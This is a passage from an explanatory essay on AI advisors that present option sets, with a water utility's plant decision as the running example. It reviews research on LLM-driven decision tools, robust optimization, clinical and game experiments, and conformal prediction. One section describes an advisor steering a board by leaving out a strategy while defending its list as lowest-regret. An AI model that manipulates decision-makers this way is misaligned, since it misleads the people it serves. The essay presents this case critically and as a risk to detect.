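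The proton study supports this advice. The researchers needed almost 50 plans to get the full gain when they grouped the 57 scenarios by how similar the physical data looked, but about 15 when they grouped them by how well the same plan performed. For the utility, two small plants on opposite banks of the river look different on a map but fail in the same scenario. Two staged plans with almost identical drawings may be a useful pair if each needs a different piece of land.

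### Decoys

A decoy is an option included only to make another look good. For example, the head of construction could add a large plant on more expensive land, which would earn 10, 50 or 90 million, depending on demand. The ordinary large plant earns 10 million more at every level of demand, so it now looks like a good choice, although the comparison doesn't show whether it is better than building in stages.

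Viappiani and Boutilier show that adding such a dominated option leaves the regret of a set unchanged. Regret is calculated as if people judged each option by its own payoffs, so an advisor can't use it to detect decoys. The advisor should remove dominated options first, but this won't remove options like the small plant on the second site, which isn't dominated because it pays 2 million more than the first site at high demand. Maximality does exclude it, because the first site has the higher expected value at all credible odds.

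### Steering by omission

An advisor can influence a decision without saying anything false by leaving out an option. Suppose a cautious board must choose a plan before it knows the demand, and picks the one with the best worst case. Given the full list, it builds in stages, which earns at least 60 million. If the advisor shows only the small and large plants, the board builds the large one, because its worst case is 20 million, compared with 10 million for the small plant. The omission costs the board 13.5 million in expected value at the original odds, and 40 million in the worst case. It also gives the head of construction what he wanted. The advisor can defend its list because this pair has the lowest regret of all six pairs.

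The same omission would not affect a board that chooses by expected value, because at those odds the board would build small either way. Steering depends on how the reader makes decisions, so an advisor that knows its user well can steer more effectively.

An advisor that learns from users' choices may also misinterpret them. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, if users choose accurately, the best set to recommend is also the question about their preferences whose answer most improves the next recommendation. This is an advantage of showing a set, but the result assumes that the advisor interprets the answer correctly. If the cautious board picks the large plant from a list of two, an advisor that mistakes this for confidence in growth will recommend more large projects next time.

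The loss formula from the credal rules can help expose an omitted option. If the probability of high demand is between 10% and 30%, a board that sees only the small and large plants could gain up to 6 million in expected value by switching from the small plant to the missing staged plan, or up to 18 million by switching from the large one. The advisor can add a note below the list: "This list leaves out building in stages, which could be worth up to 18 million more than the large plant." A manager can check that note against the payoff table if the advisor also provides the table. The advisor can't flag a strategy it never considered, so the manager should still ask the engineers what is missing.

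## Having software compute the recommendation

A manager can check an advisor's list against a payoff table, but someone or something has to produce the table and do the calculations. A language model can write the whole answer, or it can describe the problem and leave the choice to ordinary software. DeLLMa and YUKTI both take the second approach. DeLLMa returns the single option with the highest expected utility, while YUKTI varies its assumptions many times and scores how well each plan performs as they change.

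*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) gives one reason to have software do the arithmetic instead of the model. In its experiment, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B decided how much stock to order before demand was known, a small version of the water utility's problem. Like people, the models tended to order too little when profit margins were high and too much when they were low, even when they were given the formula for the best order. GPT-4 strayed up to 70% further from the best order than people did, though GPT-4o came close to it. These models are old, and newer ones may well apply the formula correctly, but a short program will do so every time.

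### DeLLMa: four steps to one answer

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) starts from a goal, a list of options and some background documents, then works in four steps.

1. **List the states.** The model names unknown factors that affect the goal, and a few possible values for each. With *k* factors and *l* values per factor, there are *l*^*k* possible states.
2. **Forecast them.** The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fixed table turns the ratings into numbers, and the program scales these so that they add up to 1 for each factor. It then draws sample states, treating the factors as independent.
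3. **Work out the utilities.** The program pairs the sampled states with every option, and the model ranks small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the goal. The program then looks for utilities *u* that fit the rankings, assuming that pair *i* beats pair *j* with probability e^*u*ᵢ / (e^*u*ᵢ + e^*u*ⱼ).
4. **Pick the best.** The program averages each option's utility over the sampled states and returns the option with the highest average.

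A person can inspect every step, which is an advantage over a paragraph of advice. But a small change in the second step can change the recommendation. Suppose the verbal scale runs from 1 to 6, and the model rates low demand "somewhat unlikely" (3), middle demand "likely" (5) and high demand "unlikely" (2). These ratings give the original odds of 30%, 50% and 20%, at which the small plant is slightly ahead. If the model rates high demand "somewhat unlikely" instead, building in stages is ahead by about 4 million. The reader sees a single confident answer in both cases.

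The independence assumption can also make the program underestimate the chance of two events happening together. A boom that brings data centers may make land scarce too. If high demand and a long delay in getting the land each have a 20% chance, the program calculates a 4% chance of both, but the true figure could be as high as 20%.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems and 120 investment problems. In the farming problems, a Californian farmer uses a government report from September 2021 to choose among two to seven fruits, and the right answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the investment problems, an investor sees 24 months of prices and picks one of up to seven stocks to hold for December 2023. With GPT-4, DeLLMa was right on 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the investment problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early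 reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. DeLLMa improved on other ways of prompting by as much as 40%, and it also improved the farming results of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5.

I would not read too much into these figures. The 120 farming problems are all the possible lists of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. The most valuable fruit appears in 63 of them, so a method that always picked it when available would be right more than half the time. The same goes for the stocks, where the best choice over a single month is also largely luck.

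The forecasts added little for GPT-4. Replacing them with equal probabilities only lowered its accuracy on the farming problems from 60.0% to 58.3% (with fewer samples than in the main test), though Claude 3's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. Much of GPT-4's gain may therefore come from having to compare the options state by state.

Plans with several steps are harder. *PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa with the small model Mistral-7B on stacking blocks when moves could go wrong. DeLLMa beat two other prompting methods on two-step tasks but got much worse as the number of steps grew. It was not designed for such tasks, and the test treated each plan as one decision. An advisor that treats "build in stages" as one decision would have the same limitation.

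### YUKTI: resampling the invented numbers

In *YUKTI*, Suyash Mishra uses a language model to write down the relationships in a problem, such as how demand depends on price. Each relationship has a range for its uncertain numbers and a label showing whether those numbers were given, taken from a benchmark or assumed. For the utility, the current plant's capacity would be given, water use per home might be a benchmark, and the number of data centers would be assumed.

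The software finds a pool of candidate plans and then draws new values for the uncertain numbers, typically 160 to 200 times. After each draw, it checks which plans still meet all the requirements and which of those no other plan dominates. The score of plan *x* is

*ρ*(*x*) = (number of draws in which *x* is feasible and undominated) / (number of draws).

The system keeps the plans that score at or above the median and recommends the one that comes closest to the best value on every goal at once. It also ranks the assumptions by how much they affect the recommendation, so the board can see which assumption to check first.

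The paper then gives a mathematical guarantee, for which it defines *ρ*(*x*) as the probability that *x* is the best plan in the pool. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of the plan in a given draw, between 0 and *V*max, and let *V*\* be the value of the best plan in that draw. When *x* is best, its regret is zero. When it isn't, its regret can't exceed *V*max. So

expected regret = *ρ* × 0 + (1 − *ρ*) × (average of *V*\* − *V*(*x*) when *x* is not best) ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × *V*max.

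The proof is correct, but the paper wrongly treats this *ρ* as the one the software calculates. Suppose the utility has a second goal, to spend as little as possible this year. Waiting costs nothing this year, so no other strategy can dominate it, and the software would give it a score of 100%. With that score, the bound implies that waiting has no expected regret. But at the original odds, its expected regret in payoff is 57 million, and it is the best strategy only 30% of the time.

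The two scores agree when there is only one goal. With several goals, a plan can be undominated without being best, so the software's score is usually higher, and using it makes the bound too low. YUKTI's recommended plans have scores of 0.95 to 1.00 in the examples, while the paper's numerical check of the theorem has a *ρ* of 0.24. A score of 0.95 from the software therefore doesn't guarantee that the expected regret is at most 5% of the largest value.

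Even the correct *ρ* is a poor basis for choosing a plan. The next table applies the theorem to the utility's payoffs, after adding 60 million to each so that the lowest is zero and *V*max is 160 million. The fourth column uses the paper's tighter version, which replaces *V*max with each plan's largest regret.

| Strategy | Chance of being best | Bound with *V*max | Bound with own largest regret | Actual expected regret |
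| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build small | 50% | 80 | 45 | 24 |
| Wait | 30% | 112 | 112 | 57 |
| Build large | 20% | 128 | 64 | 39 |
| Build in stages | 0% | 160 | 40 | 25.5 |

Building in stages is not the best strategy at any level of demand, so it ranks last under the simple bound. Its actual expected regret is only 1.5 million more than the small plant's, and the tighter bound ranks it first.

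### What the tests show

In its two main tests, YUKTI picks the plan by its average value in the worst 25% of cases, not by *ρ*. For the utility, that measure would favor building in stages (60 million, compared with 24 million for the small plant).

The first test concerns three ways to get more people screened for cancer: mailing them test kits, sending text messages and helping them through the process. The optimizer has data from published trials on the effect of each one alone, but not on their combined effect. In the test world, the combined effect is much smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A simple plan that uses all three has an average regret of 1.091. The robust plan uses only one and has an average regret of 0.021, which is 98% lower. Its regret in the worst tenth of cases is 92% lower.

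Mishra built the test world, and the robust method had a large hint about it. In half of its draws, the method assumed that combined measures have diminishing returns, which is the problem the test world contained. The result shows that a robust plan does well when somebody has correctly guessed what kind of mistake the model contains. Testing the plan when the guess is wrong would be more informative.

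The second test uses public records of 41,188 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank. For each group of clients, a rule determines whether to call a mobile or a landline and how often. The table gives the share of clients who said yes, averaged over 12 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Rule | Clients who said yes |
| --- | --- |
| What the bank actually did | 11.4% |
| Highest estimated rate | 14.6% |
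| Robust rule | 15.2% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 17.4% |

The robust rule did 34% better than the bank and 4% better than picking the highest estimate, so most of the improvement came from using the data at all. The robust rule also reduced the optimizer's curse, with its estimated results 2.0 percentage points too high instead of 2.6. But the number of calls each client received was not random. Clients who say yes early need no more calls, for example, so making few calls may look more effective than it is.

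When Mishra trained the rules on earlier calls and tested them on later ones, the robust rule did worse than the bank's own practice (21.4% versus 24.7%) because the share of clients who said yes had roughly tripled over time. Testing on later data is more relevant for a utility planning decades ahead.

In a third test, a simulation of drug marketing, the robust plan raised new prescriptions by 12%. A simpler plan that also obeyed the legal limits raised new prescriptions by 15% and did better in the bad cases too.

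*YUKTI* also reports that an unnamed reasoning model had about 47 times the regret of the robust plan on the screening problem (1.03 against 0.022). The model received the correct effects of the separate measures and added them up, but only the robust method had the information that these effects might overlap. So the comparison doesn't show that language models can't solve such problems, and it is no evidence about newer models. A fair test would give both the same information.

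Mishra reports that when a plan is built in stages and an early choice changes how well later actions work, each stage can score very well even though the whole plan is poor. In a simulation with a strong link between two stages, the combined score was about 0.96, but the plan was almost never the best one.

### Resampling is still probabilistic

Resampling only partly deals with deep uncertainty, because someone has to choose the distribution to draw from, just as someone has to choose the scenarios behind a robustness score. With a 30% chance of low demand, if the advisor draws the chance of high demand evenly between 10% and 40%, the small plant has a higher expected value than building in stages in 40% of the draws. If the range is 10% to 30%, the small plant has the higher expected value in 60% of the draws. The experts who disagree about the odds will also disagree about the range.

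YUKTI can also swap in different relationships as well as different numbers, which helps when people disagree about the model. Someone still has to list the alternative relationships and specify how often to use each one. It would help to repeat the whole calculation under several distributions and report whether the recommendation changes. The advisor could also run scenario discovery on the draws.

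### Language models and robust optimization

Robust optimization does not use probabilities. The planner specifies the values to guard against, called the uncertainty set, and a program called a solver looks for the best plan that meets every requirement for every value in the set.

Say the utility has five wells that should each supply 10 million gallons a day but might supply only 7 million. If the set allows all five to fall short at once, the utility can count on 35 million gallons. If it allows at most two full shortfalls, the utility can count on 44 million. The second set is less cautious, and an engineer who knows the wells has to decide whether that is safe.

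An uncertainty set can contain infinitely many values, so someone first has to rewrite the problem in a form that a solver can handle, called the robust counterpart. With *x* wells that might all fall short, this is easy, because the supply is 7*x*. Other sets need harder mathematics. Bertsimas and Margaritis (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens*, had ChatGPT 3.5 rewrite problems this way, using prompts that contained the necessary rules. It made few or no errors on simple problems but could make mistakes on complicated ones.

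Models may also solve the problem for only one scenario that looks bad, as *DAOpt* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often did. This would fail for the water utility, because the small plant does worst when demand is high and the large plant does worst when demand is low. An advisor that planned only for high demand would build the large plant and ignore the risk of low demand.

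Their own system gave the models examples and a software library for robust problems. With GPT-4o, its most cautious version met all the requirements in 80% of new cases, compared with 27% for a plan that GPT-4o based on average values. But that version produced a valid solution for only 31% of the problems in the first place.

Newer models are much better at the mathematics. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested three of them on 64 small problems. They also gave each model a memory of eight lessons, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had drawn from its earlier mistakes.

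| Model | Correct without the memory | Correct with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81.2% | 88.5% |

On 32 problems written in plain language, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the memory got 81.3% right. The researchers supplied the uncertainty set for each problem, so they didn't test whether a model could work out how many wells can fail together.

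### Getting the problem right

Real problems seldom come with numbers that are ready to use. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) moved the data of textbook problems into separate tables, so that models had to pick out the relevant figures, calculate some and forecast others. None of the ten models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 0.77 out of 1, even with partial credit for close answers. The water utility would need all three skills to fill in its payoff table.

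*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on professional work. It took 31 tasks from paid consulting projects and let 11 models question a simulated client who knew the business but no mathematics. The models wrote and ran their own programs. Grok 4.6 did best, with plans that met every requirement in 88% of its runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 85%. Plans that met every requirement were on average 97% to 101% as good as the human experts' plans, depending on the model, though each model's average covers only the tasks it managed. Plans that broke a requirement accounted for about 86% of Grok 4.6's overall gap to the experts.

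A language model that uses a solver can optimize about as well as a consultant, and the main danger is that it solves the wrong problem. Such mistakes are hard to notice. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that the typical failure is now a program that runs without errors and returns the best answer to a different problem from the one the user posed.

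One remedy is to apply option sets to the formulation. In *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026) generate many versions of the problem and have a language model rank them. They then add versions to a list in rank order until the combined probability of generating the listed versions is at least 1 − *α*. If *α* = 0.2 and three versions have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 30%, in order of rank, the list needs all three to reach 80%.

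If the ranking agrees with human judgment, the list contains exactly the best versions. If only the probabilities agree with human judgment, a list of *k* versions contains more than a share (1 − 2*α*)/*k* of the best *k*, provided that *α* is below 0.5. This never guarantees more than one of the best *k*. In a test on 25 problems with GPT-5.4 nano, judged by GPT-5.4, the worst version on such a list scored higher on average than the worst in a random selection. For the utility, two versions might differ on whether higher prices reduce demand, and the board should know about that dispute.

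### Who should do what

These results suggest the following division of work:

| Who | Work | For the water utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Read the documents, draft the goals, requirements and relationships, ask about gaps, write the code, explain the results | Find the permit rules and ask whether the land is available |
| Solver and other software | Calculate payoffs, check requirements, run the scenarios, compute regrets and switching points | Find that building in stages overtakes the small plant at a 22% chance of high demand |
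| People | Set the goals and limits, judge the ranges, approve the formulation, make the choice | Decide whether the utility could live with 10 million |

The model should be free to ask questions throughout the work. Wang and colleagues found that later questions sometimes resolved a larger share of problems than early ones. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) sensibly proposes that the system should correct an error by itself only if the description allows just one correction, and otherwise ask. For example, if the brief gives the plant's capacity as 40 in one place and 400 in another, and nothing else settles which is right, the advisor should ask.

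The manager can catch some mistakes without reading any code, by trying cases with known answers. If the manager sets the chance of one level of demand to 100%, for example, the program should choose the best strategy in that column of the payoff table. These checks would expose a reversed sign or swapped columns, but not a missing requirement. The advisor should therefore also list every requirement in plain language for the plant's operator to read before anyone runs the solver.

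## Presenting options to people: what experiments show

After the software finds that building in stages becomes better than the small plant when the chance of high demand reaches 22%, the board still has to read the result and choose. Two large experiments tested how well people choose when an AI gives them a short list. In a medical study, the lists made no clear difference. In a firefighting game, players who had to choose from a list did much better than players who could choose anything.

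### Physicians and imperfect advice

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often lowers blood pressure. Physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that finds the 100 most similar past patients, calculates their death rate under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate.

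In the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' own decisions. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed greatly. Physicians also most want help with these cases, so the researchers used them for their experiment.

They wrote up six complex cases from real patients and gave each of 228 US critical care physicians four to six of them. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice:

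- **Recommended treatment:** the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to consider:** the two or three plans with the lowest risk, always including the recommended one.
- **Options to avoid:** the one to three plans with the highest risk.

Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had rated all the treatments beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

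| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The recommended treatment's leads of 8.4 points over the options to consider (p = 0.14) and 9.2 points over no advice (p = 0.077) could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that one recommendation is better than a list. It also gives no sign that the lists helped, since physicians who saw options to consider did almost exactly as well as those who received no advice.

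The researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave the same pattern of significant results. But another analysis, which counted "good enough" treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice, found that the single recommendation did significantly better than the list (p = 0.042) and no advice (p = 0.008). This is weak support for the single recommendation, because it comes from one of several alternative analyses.

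### How physicians improved weak advice

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a good treatment far more often than the recommended treatment was good. To find out how, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and looked at the treatments one step away from the recommended one.

When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose one of these neighboring plans 38.8% of the time, up from 25.5% without advice. When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, the neighboring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Many physicians apparently treated a poor recommendation as a draft to correct, often keeping the part about fluids and changing the part about vasopressors.

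In one case, a 63-year-old woman had sepsis from a kidney infection. When physicians received a single recommendation, the share who planned to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because none of its 12 plans depended on the patient's response.

The recommendation also led some physicians to choose bad plans. Physicians chose the recommended plan itself 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

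Physicians given options made fewer corrections. When the listed plans were poor, they picked one 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without advice, and they moved to neighboring plans no more often than unaided physicians. Some disliked having to choose between conflicting plans. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

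This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers added the analysis of neighboring plans after collecting the data, and a handful of comments is weak evidence. The lists were also simpler than the option sets the water utility's advisor could give. They ranked treatments by estimated risk of death but did not explain when each option fails. An equivalent list for the utility would name the small plant and the staged plan as the two best, without mentioning that the small plant does badly if demand is high.

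### Limited choices in a firefighting game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people online to play 10 rounds each of a game about a forest fire. The map is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbors. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

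An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, gave each burning tile a value for how useful it would be to put out next. The system rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1 and let the player choose only among tiles that came close to the best one. A tile was on the list if

*q*(tile) + *W* ≥ *q*(best tile) − *ε*.

Here *q* is the rescaled value, *ε* sets how much freedom the player has, and *W* is a small random number, usually below 0.02. If four tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3, with *ε* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.01, the player can choose between the first two. The player can choose any burning tile when *ε* is 1, and the AI makes nearly all the choices when *ε* is 0.

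The random number helps with tuning because it makes the average score change smoothly with *ε*, so a result at one setting is also informative about nearby settings. Without it, a tiny change in *ε* could add a tile to the list in many situations at once.

The researchers tried about 40 settings, with 400 games at each. They then used the recorded games to test a faster way to find the best setting. Their algorithm splits the range of *ε* in half and tries the midpoint of each half. It drops any part that scores much worse than the best, splits the remaining parts again, and plays more games at each midpoint in every round. It found better settings than an even search with the same number of games.

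At the best setting, with *ε* around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The measure counts tiles that catch fire as negative points, so the players with help presumably lost about 30% fewer tiles than those without it. On that reading, the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the players' own judgment added a little.

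The researchers chose the best setting from the same games they used to measure it, so the optimizer's curse probably makes both measured gains slightly too high. This bias hardly matters for the 30% gain but could matter for the 2.31% gain. However, several settings beat the AI, which makes it less likely that the small gain is just luck.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter:

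| | Sepsis study | Firefighting game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing outside the list | Allowed | Impossible |
| Quality of the AI | Worse than unaided physicians in these cases | Much better than unaided players |
| Feedback | None reported | The fire's spread after every move, and a score after every game |

A mandatory list protects people from their own mistakes but exposes them to the AI's. This helped in the game, where the AI was the better player, but would have made choices much worse in the sepsis cases. The researchers estimated the effect of always following the advice by using the choices of unaided physicians that happened to match it. For the options to consider, this estimate roughly shows the effect of a mandatory list. With one, 31.2% of choices would have been optimal, compared with 47.9% when physicians were free to ignore the list.

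*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) directly compared mandatory and optional lists by having 2,751 people sort pictures into 16 categories with the help of an AI's list. Some could pick only from the list, while others also had a button marked "Other". People did better without the button at every competitive setting of the system. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why: people who could leave the list got fewer cases right when it lacked the correct answer than they got wrong when it included the correct answer.

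The AI again did better than the people, getting 84.8% of pictures right compared with 76.0%. The people had no relevant information that the AI lacked. A water board's decision is different because people may know things the AI doesn't. The plant's operator may know that a site floods, or a board member may know that a developer is short of money. An advisor that restricted the board to its list would prevent the board from using such knowledge, and no board would accept that restriction anyway.

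Feedback may also explain part of the difference. Players could see within seconds whether a move had worked, and they had ten games to learn how far to trust the list. The physicians had at most five cases with advice and could not watch any patient recover. But neither experiment varied only the feedback, so its effect is a guess. A utility that builds one plant in a generation gets even less feedback than physicians get in their daily work.

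### Lists with a guarantee

Lists of possible answers that people may ignore can help under favorable conditions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photos, judging the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which is a list that gets longer when the AI is less certain. All participants were free to give any answer, practiced on 20 examples first, and saw the correct answer after each question.

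Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people did significantly better with the conformal sets in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. Most of the advantage came from questions where the conformal set contained only one answer. So the experiment supports giving one answer when the AI's confidence is high and several when it is low, rather than always giving a list. In two of the three tasks, however, the AI's top answer alone was right more often than the people it assisted.

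A conformal set is easy to build. Suppose the utility has a model that gives the probabilities that next year's demand in each district will be low, middle or high.

1. Collect past cases that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model was badly surprised.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, such as 10%. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − *α*) × (99 + 1), which is the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
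4. For a new district, list every level of demand whose score would be at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives 20% to low demand, 70% to middle and 10% to high, the list is "low or middle". The method guarantees that

Pr(the true answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − *α*,

even if the model's probabilities are poor. With a poor model, the lists just get longer.

The guarantee is an average over many cases, so the chance that this particular list is right may be higher or lower than 90%. Suppose 80% of the districts are stable and 20% are growing fast. If the lists are right 97.5% of the time in the stable districts and 60% of the time in the growing ones, the average is still 90%. The manager would mostly need the lists for the growing districts, where they are wrong 40% of the time.

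The new case must also be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases makes no statistical difference. A region about to get its first data center doesn't meet this condition. The guarantee also doesn't account for the consequences of leaving out an outcome. In the example, the list leaves out high demand, the only level at which the small plant does badly.

### What to do with the list

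The more basic problem is that people can't tell from a conformal set which of its members are more credible, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Someone who wants the best average result therefore has no single correct way to use the set.

The utility's payoff table shows how much this can matter. Say the board believes that low demand has a 30% chance, middle demand 60% and high demand 10%. Then it receives a conformal set that says "middle or high", with 90% coverage. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which people might respond, and three of them lead the board to three different plants. The figures are in millions of dollars:

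| How the board uses "middle or high" | Build small | Build in stages | Build large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It gives the list a 90% chance and keeps its own relative odds within it | 78.7 | 72.9 | 61.1 |
| It treats both levels as equally likely and ignores low demand | 50 | 72.5 | 80 |
| It prepares for the worst payoff on the list | 10 | 70 | 60 |

The first way favors the small plant, the second favors the large plant, and the third favors building in stages. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the third way is the best strategy for someone who knows only the coverage and wants the best worst-case outcome. That strategy may suit a doctor who must not miss a cancer, but a board that wants the highest average payoff would need probabilities instead.

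Reliable probabilities would solve the problem for a board with no information of its own. But they are hard to get when there are many possible answers, and people with information the model lacks should not simply adopt its odds. Hullman and colleagues don't reject prediction sets, but they argue that researchers should find out how people use them before relying on the guarantee. When an advisor has good odds, it is sensible to put them next to the list and say where they came from.

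Conformal sets also list possible facts, such as levels of demand, rather than actions the board could take. A guarantee that the list includes the true level of demand doesn't carry over to a list of strategies. For example, a list of the best strategy for each possible level would never include building in stages, because that isn't the best strategy for any single level.

### Scenarios or a forecast

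How an advisor presents the future can change which option people choose, even when the options stay the same. In 2017, Gong, Lempert and colleagues published an experiment in which people had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. One group used a tool that presented the future as scenarios, and the other group's tool presented it as a forecast. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust ones significantly more often, seemingly mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

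This is encouraging for anyone who wants robust decisions, but they aren't always better. A scenario display that gives high demand as much space as middle demand might lead the board to build in stages and unintentionally give up 9 million in expected value, at its odds of 30%, 60% and 10%. The advisor should print each scenario's odds at the top of its column if the board trusts them, and can print the switching point of 22% instead if it doesn't.

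### Whether long lists put people off

In a 2000 experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store. When it offered 6 jams, 30% of the shoppers who stopped bought one. When it offered 24, only 3% did. Psychologists call it choice overload when having more options makes people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice.

Later evidence was much less clear. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average overload effect of almost zero, although the results varied widely. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman investigated this variation in a second meta-analysis and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

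At least the first three conditions could apply to a board choosing a treatment plant, but the studies mostly concern consumer products and much longer lists, so they provide little evidence on whether an advisor should show one strategy or three. The physicians in the sepsis study had trouble with lists of two or three treatments, but they commented on conflicting advice, not the number of options.

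The image-labeling study is closer to the advisor's problem. When the list included the right answer and the picture was not too easy, people picked the right answer more often from a shorter list. But a shorter list is more likely to leave the right answer out. An advisor faces the same trade-off, so it should add an option only if that option covers a situation the others handle badly.

### Laying out the answer

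None of these experiments tested a recommendation that comes with one alternative and a condition for switching to it, so the evidence for that layout is indirect. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the reader open further options, which keeps the simplicity that seemed to help the physicians. Because a recommendation also draws people toward it when it is wrong, the advisor should put the reason to reject it nearby, not in an appendix.

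The advisor can make a recommendation easier to correct by separating its parts. A board that reads "build in stages" can only accept or refuse. If the advisor lists the size of the first stage, the land purchase and the trigger for expansion separately, the board can keep the plan and change one of them, much as the physicians kept the fluids and changed the drugs. Warnings should follow the advice instead of replacing it. In the sepsis study, 23 physicians who saw only options to avoid said that they would rather know what to do. (In health care, US rules for medical software also bear on the choice between one recommendation and a list.)

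Whether to add reasons or probabilities seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test and ChatGPT-5's answers to them. The researchers picked questions so that 60% of the AI's answers were right.

| What people saw | Questions they got right |
| --- | --- |
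| The AI's answer | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for every option | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% |

With visual puzzles, however, neither explanations nor probabilities made a significant difference, probably because people can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than a description of a pattern. The groups had only 20 people each, and even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. A water utility's advisor should therefore give reasons that the manager can check, such as a payoff in the table, and should not treat the manager's confidence as a sign that the explanation worked.

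Suppose now that the board has to choose this month, and that its experts put the chance of high demand between 10% and 40%. The advisor could write:

> **We recommend building in stages**, which earns between 60 and 75 million at every level of demand we tested, provided you can get the land for the later stages. The main alternative, the small plant, earns 15 to 20 million more than this at low or middle demand, but only 10 million in total at high demand. Assuming a 30% chance of low demand, the small plant is the better choice if you put the chance of high demand below 22% and the utility could get through on 10 million. If you build in stages, the next stage should start when peak demand and signed contracts with data centers together reach 80% of capacity, or earlier if building it would take more than five years. The full table is below.

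The large plant appears only in the table, because the experts' entire range for the chance of high demand is below the 50% that this plant would need. The small and large plants would be the better pair to show only if the board could decide later and pick the right one more than two-thirds of the time.

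## Checking the output against US rules for medical software

The water utility's advisor can give one recommendation or several, whichever helps the board more. A company that makes similar software for US physicians also has to consider the law, because the number of options the software shows can determine whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its clearance or approval before a company can sell them.

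### The four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency's current reading of this exclusion is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or raw signals from lab tests or sensors such as heart monitors.
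2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyzes or prints information such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
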